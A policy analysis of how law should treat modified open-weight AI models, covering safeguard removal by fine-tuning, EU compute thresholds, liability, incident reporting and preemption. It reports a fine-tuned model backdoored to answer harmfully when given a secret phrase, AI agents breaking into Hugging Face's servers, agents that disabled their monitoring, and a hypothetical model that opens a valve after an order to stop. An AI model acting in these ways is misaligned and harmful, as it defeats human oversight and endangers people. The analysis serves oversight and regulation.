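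The test covered two kinds of catastrophic risk, so it doesn't show whether a modified chatbot will give bad advice about medicines. Attackers may also find better training methods after the release, when the developer can't withdraw the weights. Comparison with existing open models becomes weaker each time someone uses it, because ten successive releases that each add "marginally" to what is available could together add a lot. A fixed threshold avoids that problem. As with other tests of dangerous abilities, an outside team should repeat the attack.

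### Safeguards that survive modification

Fine-tuning can undo refusals because the underlying ability is still in the weights. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data to keep the model from learning it. Anyone who wants the ability back must then teach it to the model, which takes more data and skill than restoring something the model already knows. Another method, circuit-breaking, trains the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested both methods and calls them "useful – but not unbreakable" for open-weight models. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing documents, and it is hard to apply to hacking, which requires much the same knowledge as good programming.

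Claims that a safeguard is durable are difficult to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies use different attacks and measures, and offers a common set, which its developers applied to 21 open-weight models. A regulator would need a common set like this before it could require a given level of resistance to tampering. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed several open-weight models, including GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family, as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

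Repairs are more promising for companies that damage a model's safety by accident. A developer can publish a small add-on to the weights that restores some refusals, and a modifier can attach it without further training. *SafeGene* (2026) tested such an add-on across five model families. Fine-tuning had raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the add-on cut it to 28.4% without reducing accuracy on the new task. Han and Takahashi built a similar patch that more than made up the average safety loss in their Llama models. They don't claim that it resists a determined attacker, and anyone can remove it.

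Another option is a separate filter, which fine-tuning the model doesn't change. In the study of dangerous medical requests, the filter Llama-Guard-3-1B caught 98.6% of them but also blocked 7.4% of harmless clinical questions, which a hospital might find hard to accept.

### How many modified models there are

Nobody has a full count of modified models. Hugging Face held 2 million models by August 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), but many of them don't generate text. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 models tagged as derivatives of four small language models. Such counts don't include versions that companies make for their own use and never upload.

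Records of where these models came from are incomplete. Uploaders mostly describe their own models, and a version that isn't tagged with its parent is missing from the recorded lineage. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice. An earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that only 14% disclosed their training data. Test results are also poorly documented. Choi and colleagues surveyed 300 popular fine-tuned models and found that three had documented results from more than one training run, and none had documentation of how often training failed.

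Knowing which models derive from which matters most when someone finds a serious flaw in a popular model. The developer can warn the makers of derivatives that are tagged as such, but it has no way to find the others. Hugging Face and similar sites could require uploaders to name the parent model and give the hash of its weights, which would take a minute or two. Some uploaders might dishonestly leave this information out, though a site could catch some of them by comparing their weights with those of well-known models.

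### When a modified model needs a new test

For ordinary products, the evidence suggests that a developer's results on refusals shouldn't be used to judge a version that someone else has fine-tuned. *SafeTune* (2026) points out that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the change. The test should put the same questions to the original and the modified model, in the languages and on the subjects that customers will use, and a person should read a sample of the answers.

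Such a test needn't be expensive. Running 1,100 questions at 1,000 tokens each would cost about $11 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, and a doctor who needs two minutes per answer could check 100 of them in under three and a half hours. But the test needs enough questions to distinguish a real change from chance. In the better of the two medical models, unsafe answers rose from 1.6% to 4.8%. In a test of 1,100 questions, that is a rise from about 18 to 53, which is very unlikely to be chance. With only 100 questions, it would be a rise from about two to five, which could easily be chance.

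Requiring this of everyone who fine-tunes a model would be excessive. Most fine-tuning has a useful purpose, such as making a model work better in Irish or sort a company's invoices, and many of the changes in safety are small or even favorable. A student whose model has three users shouldn't have to hire a doctor to check it. Since neither compute nor the size of the change predicts the risk well, the duty should depend mainly on how many people use the modified model and what they use it for. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that EU law leaves unclear how much change counts as substantial.

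Retesting a modified model mainly catches accidental damage, because someone who modifies a model can hide the damage from the test. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023. Their altered GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase. A regulator who suspects concealment would have to examine the training data as well as the model's answers.

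Most of the 2026 evidence also comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are cheap to study. Larger models may refuse harmful requests more reliably after modification, or they may do more damage when they stop refusing. Developers that sell fine-tuning of their best models could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing refusal rates before and after fine-tuning for a random sample of customers' models, without naming the customers.

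## Assigning responsibility to those who modify a model

A firm with 12 employees downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 20,000 conversations between doctors and patients. It sells the result to a pharmacy chain as a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The fine-tuning has made the model less cautious, as it sometimes does, but nobody at the firm notices. Six months later the chatbot tells a customer that two drugs are safe to take together, and the customer ends up in the hospital.

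Four parties could be held responsible for this hypothetical accident: the developer of the original model, the firm that modified it, the pharmacy chain that deployed it and the website that hosted the weights. The firm's fine-tuning is far too small to trigger obligations under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The American frontier laws don't clearly cover firms that modify models, and wouldn't apply to this one anyway. China would probably require the firm to test its chatbot before launch.

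### What each party knows and controls

| Party | What it knows | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | How it trained the model and what its own tests found | The model up to the moment of release |
| Modifier (the firm) | Its training data and the chatbot's purpose | Whether to fine-tune, test, repair and sell the model |
| Deployer (the pharmacy chain) | What customers ask and complain about | Whether to offer the chatbot, and whether a pharmacist checks its answers |
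| Host of the weights | Who uploaded the model and how often people download it | Whether the file stays available and what warnings appear beside it |

No one in the table has all the relevant information. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that modifiers may know too little about the original model to notice when they have damaged its safeguards, while developers can't predict every modification. Because the firm has the model's weights, it can run any test it likes and try to repair the model. If it had used the developer's hosted fine-tuning service, the developer would have shared that control.

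*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues for assigning duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the pharmacy case, the first three mostly point to the firm, which chose the data, could foresee that people would rely on the answers, and collects the fees. Capability points to the developer, which may employ hundreds of people who know how to test a model. A law could therefore require the firm to run the test and the developer to supply the questions and its own results.

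Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, favor putting duties on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, which often means one developer rather than a thousand downstream companies. This works for a fault in the original weights but less well for damage that each modifier causes with its own data, because the developer would have to repeat the work for every modifier.

### The EU's one-third rule

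The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify when a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, which the AI Act doesn't. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

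Suppose the developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the firm's 20,000 conversations contain 10 million:

Original training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

A third of the original figure is 2.1 × 10^24, so the firm is 500,000 times below the threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the amount of text matters, and the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

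If a modifier has no way to know or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, which is 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The costs in the table assume a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour.

| Amount of training | Operations | Approximate chip cost |
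|---|---|---|
| The firm's fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^18 | $6 |
| Fallback line, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 |
| One-third line for this model | 2.1 × 10^24 | $2.9 million |
| Fallback line, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |

For this model, the fallback is 63 times stricter than the normal rule, so a modifier that comes close to it has good reason to find out the true figure. The pharmacy firm is about 8,000 times below the fallback.

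A company whose modification exceeds the threshold takes on a provider's duties. For a model without systemic risk, these duties cover only the modification. The company must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of those data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties, including model evaluations and incident reporting.

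The European Commission deliberately set this threshold high. In its published answers to common questions, it explains that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most companies can build on existing models without excessive burdens. It expects a modification above the threshold to change a model enough that regulators and customers need to know about it, and to use enough new data to raise copyright questions. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

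The threshold is relative because training on the same text takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations could therefore cover a modification to a large model but not the same modification to a small one. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today but expects more to do so as companies spend more on them.

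### Gaps around the line

Several small modifications can add up to a large one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether to count them together, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. If each modification came from a different company, no single company's total would show how much the model had changed overall.

A modifier can also take a model past the threshold for systemic risk without becoming its provider. Suppose a company starts with a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the threshold of 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. Hacker and Holweg describe a clause in the Commission's consultation document that would have covered this company because of the combined total. The final guidelines leave that clause out of their rules on modifiers. The Commission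 could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, but restoring the clause would be simpler.

The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may also be an important factor in deciding who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through a developer's service. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, so there is no new model if the developer counts as the modifier. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that newer answers from the AI Office also tie a modifier's duties to its control over the resulting system.

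The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Why compute is a poor guide to responsibility

The main criticism of the rule is that the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of the risk it adds. Experiments have shown that fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Compute is also a poor measure of gains in capability, which the rule is supposed to track. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools. Most of these techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, which is under a thirtieth of the Commission's threshold.

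Some modifications use no training compute. A company can rewrite the system prompt or connect the model to a collection of documents that it searches before answering. Hacker and Holweg compare a model that searches an ordinary company archive with one that searches the files of a nuclear oversight agency. The second could be far more dangerous, although neither modification changes the model's weights.

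One proposal would keep the one-third compute threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed a major risk. This is better than using compute alone, and a scan would probably flag the pharmacy chatbot, since wrong advice about medicines is an obvious danger. But a scan finds only the risks people think of. A company that fine-tunes a model to sort invoices has little reason to suspect that the model will become more willing to help with crimes. The company also does its own scan, and finding a major risk would bring it more work.

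For modifications below the line, it is unclear who must keep the model's documentation accurate. The guidelines don't address this, but Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. The exception is when the modifier sells the model under its own name. This reading is hardly workable for open weights, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the developer anything. If the pharmacy firm keeps the original name, the model's developer could be responsible for documenting a change it doesn't know about.

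The firm might still have duties because of its product. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the Act regulates models and the systems built from them separately, and that different companies can be responsible for each. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that becomes high-risk when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area. A chatbot that advises patients on treatment could well be a medical device that needs outside certification, which would make it high-risk. The firm might try to avoid this by describing its product as a source of general health information. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus delays some of the Act's requirements, so the high-risk duties may not apply yet.

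### American and Chinese rules for modifiers

The American state laws count fine-tuning toward their threshold of 10^26 operations, but it is unclear whose fine-tuning counts. The Illinois General Assembly counted the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It defined a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model.

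Suppose a company uses 10^19 operations to fine-tune someone else's open-weight model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. On a broad reading, the company has trained a frontier model, because the definition counts the original training run and doesn't expressly require the same company to have done it. On a narrow reading, it hasn't, because a company must have used more than 10^26 operations itself.

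The narrow reading seems more likely. "Using computing power" most naturally describes what the person training the model does, and "the developer" suggests a single company. The broad reading would also have strange results. A two-person startup would have to publish transparency reports, and a retailer with $600 million in revenue would need a safety framework and a yearly audit because it fine-tuned a customer-service assistant.

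But the narrow reading leaves a gap. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the resulting model has been trained with more than 10^26 operations, yet neither company used that many. California and New York have materially the same definition, so they have the same gap. A legislature could close it by covering anyone whose modifications take a model past the threshold or add more than, say, 10^25 operations to a frontier model.

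The federal FRONTIER Act would place more of the responsibility on the original developer, because releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it can count as a substantial modification. Before doing either, the developer would therefore have to consider what modifiers might do.

None of these American rules would apply to the pharmacy chatbot. Its model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and one wrong answer about medicines would not meet the legal definition of a catastrophe.

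China's rule depends on how a company uses a model. If a product only calls a model whose developer has already completed the full security assessment and filing, it can go through a lighter registration with a local office of the internet regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 105 such registrations in 2024, less than half the number of new full filings.

The pharmacy firm changed the weights, so it would probably have to complete the full filing, including the standard safety tests. If the firm had written a long system prompt instead of fine-tuning, it could probably have used the lighter route. This line is clearer than the American one, but it would miss changes to instructions like those behind the Grok incidents.

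### Other rules, tried on the pharmacy chatbot

A law could require new tests whenever a modification changes a model's behavior, however little compute it took. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research center, propose two ways to measure such a change. One scores both models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences. The other puts the same multiple-choice questions to both models and measures how far their answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

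Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the original model and the pharmacy version each answer 80% of a set of medical questions correctly, with four options per question. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so they would agree by chance on about 65%. If they actually agree on 90%, the similarity is about 0.71, where 1 means that they always agree. The fine-tuning has changed some answers, although the two total scores are the same.

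Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare broad abilities, because general-purpose models are defined by the range of tasks they can do. That would be the wrong choice for the pharmacy chatbot, which may reason as well as before but is now more likely to give dangerous advice. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, but leave this problem to later work. They set no threshold for either measure because they regard that as a policy decision.

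A rule based on changed behavior is also circular, because a company has to test its modified model to find out whether the rule requires testing. An inexpensive first comparison of how the original and modified versions answer the same dangerous questions would mostly solve this. If unsafe answers had increased by more than chance could explain, the company would have to repair the model or commission a full evaluation before selling it.

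Requiring developers to pass on documentation would help the firm choose those questions. The EU normally requires providers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. But it exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk, and the model in this example would qualify if its license and published information met the conditions. The firm might then receive only a public summary of the training data and whatever else the developer chose to publish. The EU should narrow this exemption. A developer that has test results for medical questions could publish them with almost no effort and without tracking who downloads the model.

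Modifiers should also give information to the original developer. Orrick recommends contracts that require modifiers to report their changes, allow audits and cover fines that result from their breach. A developer that hosts its model can insist on these terms, but one that publishes its weights would struggle to collect reports from thousands of strangers. Even with a contract, a 12-person firm is unlikely to be able to cover a large fine.

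License terms could instead forbid medical use or allow it only after testing. The Commission says a license isn't free and open-source if it removes the right to use, modify or redistribute the model. But it accepts reasonable, safety-oriented limits on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A requirement to test before offering medical advice would probably qualify, but a ban on all fine-tuning would not. An honest firm would comply with the license. If a firm ignored the terms, the developer would have to discover the violation and sue, with little to gain.

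Liability gives the firm a financial reason to be careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a manufacturer under the directive. They want the directive and the AI Act to share a definition of "substantial" based on risk as well as compute. Using the one-third compute threshold alone would be a mistake, since almost no modifier would meet it. Even if its changes aren't substantial, the firm should be liable as the maker of the finished chatbot.

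If several parties are liable, a court can divide the cost among them according to fault. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model so that experts can find out where a failure came from. Suppose an expert puts the customer's question to each model 200 times. If the original gives the dangerous answer 10 times and the modified version gives it 150 times, the fine-tuning caused most of the danger. If the original gives it 140 times instead, the developer may owe a large share, unless it had warned against medical use. The pharmacy chain might also owe something if it had ignored earlier complaints. The customer shouldn't have to wait for the parties to settle this, and can claim the full amount from any liable party under the directive.

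But liability applies only after someone has been hurt, and a firm with 12 employees may be unable to pay. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the firm and the pharmacy chain could be the only parties worth suing. Requiring insurance for medical chatbots would help cover claims the firm couldn't pay. It would also help prevent harm, because an insurer would probably ask for test results before selling a policy.

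Imposing duties on the websites that host models would do little in this case, because the host saw one download and never received the modified version. The Commission's guidelines treat the company that uploads a model as its provider, rather than the website that stores it. A host could still warn registered users if someone found a serious flaw in the original model, and run automatic safety tests on its most popular models. These measures would be more useful against modified models that spread publicly, such as a medical version with 50,000 downloads a month.

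Of these rules, only the comparison test would have had a good chance of catching the fault before the customer asked the question. Liability and insurance would give the firm a reason to run the test properly, which matters because regulators can't supervise everyone who modifies a model. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organizations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 in 2023.

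### The open-weight objection

Supporters of open weights have a serious objection to making developers responsible for other people's modifications. Once the weights are public, the developer can't see who changes them, withdraw a bad version or require a test. If developers had to pay for harm caused by strangers' modifications, a cautious company would stop publishing weights, and a university or nonprofit might have to stop.

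The public would lose a lot without open models. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study the weights directly, and a small firm can adapt a model to a language that the large developers neglect. Open models also give customers an alternative if a hosted service raises its prices or changes its model without warning. Many modifications make a model safer or more useful, and a developer that feared being sued would have reason to discourage these as well.

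But developers choose to publish the weights, knowing that people will modify the model. Teichmann notes that the AI Act relaxes some duties for open models because their developers have given up control over later use. Taken too far, this principle would reward a company for making its model impossible to recall. The EU limits this problem by relaxing none of the duties for open models with systemic risk. Developers can also learn a good deal about the risks of modification before release by trying to build the most dangerous version themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

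This reply is persuasive for catastrophic risks. If a skilled team can modify a model so that it substantially helps someone make a pathogen, it matters little that the developer would never meet that person. Criminals won't register their modifications or run the required tests, so a law can do little once the developer releases the weights. The developer should have to test whether the model can be modified this way before releasing it, and should be held responsible for a careless release.

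The reply is much weaker for ordinary harms. No developer can check how its model will handle every medicine after every possible round of fine-tuning, but a pharmacy chatbot has an identifiable seller who can check how that chatbot handles them. Williams and colleagues expect that regulating original developers will be necessary to reduce the risks from modification, and that modifiers will also need duties where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also warn that developers could respond by restricting modifications too much.

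A reasonable division would make the developer of an open-weight model responsible for dangerous abilities that others could foreseeably bring out, and for reporting honestly what it tested. Whoever turns the model into a product would be responsible for how that product behaves. A student who uploads an experimental version would only have to state what changed and which model it came from.

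## Reporting incidents, enforcing the rules and dividing authority

When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, California's frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

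### What developers must report

The threshold is the definition of a critical safety incident. The Illinois General Assembly adopted essentially the same definition as California, with four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
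- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, Illinois requires developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. California has the same limit, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains.

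The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A short deadline lets officials warn other possible victims while the warning is still useful. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a report on day 15 would have been too late. Illinois asks only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, so a company can report within three days even if it still knows little. The bigger weakness is that the developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to, so the state may never learn what went wrong. Illinois should require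 follow-up reports, as the EU code does.

### An incident under the Illinois rules

Suppose a chemical company uses a frontier model to run maintenance at its Illinois plants. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a valve opens at the wrong time and hot liquid burns two workers. The company tells the developer that morning, but nobody knows yet whether the model or a technician opened the valve. The 72-hour reporting period hasn't started, because the developer doesn't have enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.

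At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the developer's engineers find a log showing that the model opened the valve after an operator ordered it to stop. The developer has until 3 p.m. on Friday to report this to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The engineers also discover that the same model controls valves at four other plants. If this creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the fire department, by 3 p.m. on Wednesday.

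The agency and the Attorney General must review the report. They may pass it to legislators, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The report is exempt from public records requests. The public might first read about the incident in the agency's anonymized yearly summary, due January 1, 2029, 22 months after it happened.

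The developer has some room to avoid reporting. The Act doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer might call the accident an ordinary malfunction. It can also delay the deadline by not reading the log, though not by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion from it. The Act also doesn't require anyone to switch off the model at the other four plants or test it again. Those decisions depend on the companies and whichever authority receives the warning.

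### Serious events outside the definition

The definition leaves out many events that a regulator would want to know about. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover more of them because it includes cases where someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, even if no one is injured.

| Event | California and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU code of practice |
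|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report | Report |
| Agents escape from a test and hack another company, and nobody is hurt | No report, on California officials' reading | Report | Probably a report, if EU rules cover unreleased models |
| A model secretly disables its monitoring during internal use | Report if catastrophic risk materially increases | Same | Unclear |
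| Criminals use a model to steal $800 million | No report | No report | Probably a report |
| Wrong advice about medicines kills 600 people in separate cases | No report | No report | Report, if the model poses systemic risk |

The type of incident in the third row may already have occurred. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether California required OpenAI to report this to the state depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they increased catastrophic risk. Because these reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. California's first anonymized summary of the reports is due after January 1, 2027.

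Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047 instead. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face hack would have been much more likely to qualify under that rule.

A broad definition could produce too many reports. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. An agency could easily sort through 80 short reports, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control" either, so a cautious developer might report every agent that ignored an instruction.

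A better definition would list specific behavior, such as accessing a computer outside the test environment, disabling monitoring or continuing after an order to stop. Developers could report serious cases within 72 hours and list minor ones in a quarterly log.

### Penalties compared with revenue

All three state laws allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations, but California does not raise its maximum, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows how long a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would take to earn each amount.

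| Rule | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | 1.6 days |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 11 days |

For a company this size, the state penalties are too small to deter a profitable violation. In the earlier example, a 30-day launch delay would cost the developer about $164 million. If its safety framework required the delay and it launched anyway, it would avoid that cost and risk a $1 million penalty, so breaking the rule would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught.

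The penalty could be larger if a court found several violations, but the Illinois Act doesn't specify whether each day counts as a separate violation. The FRONTIER Act does specify this, and it would also let courts order a developer to comply, which the Illinois Act doesn't expressly mention. Bad publicity may deter a large developer more than the penalty does, but only if people hear about the violation.

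In Illinois, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the main penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. California's penalties also apply to large developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue would therefore have to report a critical safety incident but wouldn't face these penalties for hiding it. Legislators could fix this by applying the penalties to every frontier developer and setting the maximum at 3% of revenue or $10 million, whichever is higher.

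Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties under the Illinois Act. The two injured workers in the example couldn't sue over a missed report, but the Act leaves their rights under other laws intact, so they could still sue for negligence.

### False statements

A small penalty for a missing report would matter less if developers faced serious consequences for lying. The Illinois ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer and covers interviews and advertisements as well as reports. Illinois also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

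The FRONTIER Act's general rule is much narrower. It would cover only statements in the transparency report, and only those the developer knew were inaccurate. A chief executive could falsely claim on television that a model had passed every test and not violate that rule, though fraud laws might still apply. Proving what a company knew usually requires internal emails or a witness, so an enforcer may depend on someone inside the company.

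### Protection for whistleblowers

California has protected whistleblowers at AI developers since January 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that the protection covers employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Illinois will add similar rules in 2027, but New York's law has none.

In Illinois, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting either a violation of the Act by the developer or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to state or federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

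Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, which makes it harder for senior executives to claim they weren't told. An officer accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the report containing the accusation.

The protection wouldn't cover a salesperson who saw a suppressed test result, though general whistleblower law might help. Also, neither state's list of protected recipients includes journalists or outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says the company's stated reason was communications with the evaluator METR. Even if that was the actual reason, the California rule might not have protected those communications. Adding evaluators whom the company has hired or invited would be a modest extension, because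 they usually have a duty of confidentiality already.

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, even though its supporters had promised federal standards on whistleblower protection when they released an earlier draft.

### What regulators have enforced

There appear to have been no public penalties or lawsuits under SB 53 itself in the law's first 11 months, including in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

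California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on November 16, using older and more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged violations and impose civil penalties.

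According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27. If that is right, investigators with subpoena power learned of many more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, according to Boone. No court has ruled on the claims.

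The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation, the total would be only about $270,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI could therefore owe far more under the older consumer law than under the new AI law.

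General laws also apply to everyday harms. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. But these laws work slowly and mostly after the harm, and they don't specify what a developer must report or by when.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2. It can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or restrict or recall a model. The EU's known steps so far are requests for information and an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. The Commission appears not to have fined a model provider yet, but a large fine needs evidence that will hold up on appeal, so four months is too short to tell whether it will.

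### Federal bills and state law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden, or "preempted", state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed California's training-data law among the laws to be preempted. According to the document, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

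In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside assessment of that risk, or incident reporting. This preemption would have no end date.

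The word "new" makes the effect on existing laws unclear. SB 53 and the Illinois audits would stay in force if it means obligations created after the federal Act, but parts of both would probably be preempted if it means obligations beyond those in the Act. The ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which somewhat supports the second reading. Congress should settle this in the text instead of leaving it to years of lawsuits.

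States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so lawsuits like California's could probably continue. They could also protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. California's chatbot law for children would mostly fall within these exceptions.

The bill would preempt state reporting rules for safety incidents involving any "AI model", but it requires reports only of critical incidents involving frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to require developers to report that a model gave adults dangerous medical advice, even though no federal rule would require it either. The state could ask a deployer, such as a pharmacy chain, for such reports, but the chain may not know that the developer's other customers have had the same problem.

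The bill's preemption would also take effect before its federal duties do. The bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security up to 180 days to set up a reporting system and gives developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the preemption applied to existing laws, developers could go months without having to report ordinary incidents to any state or federal office. Delaying the preemption until the federal duties start would fix this.

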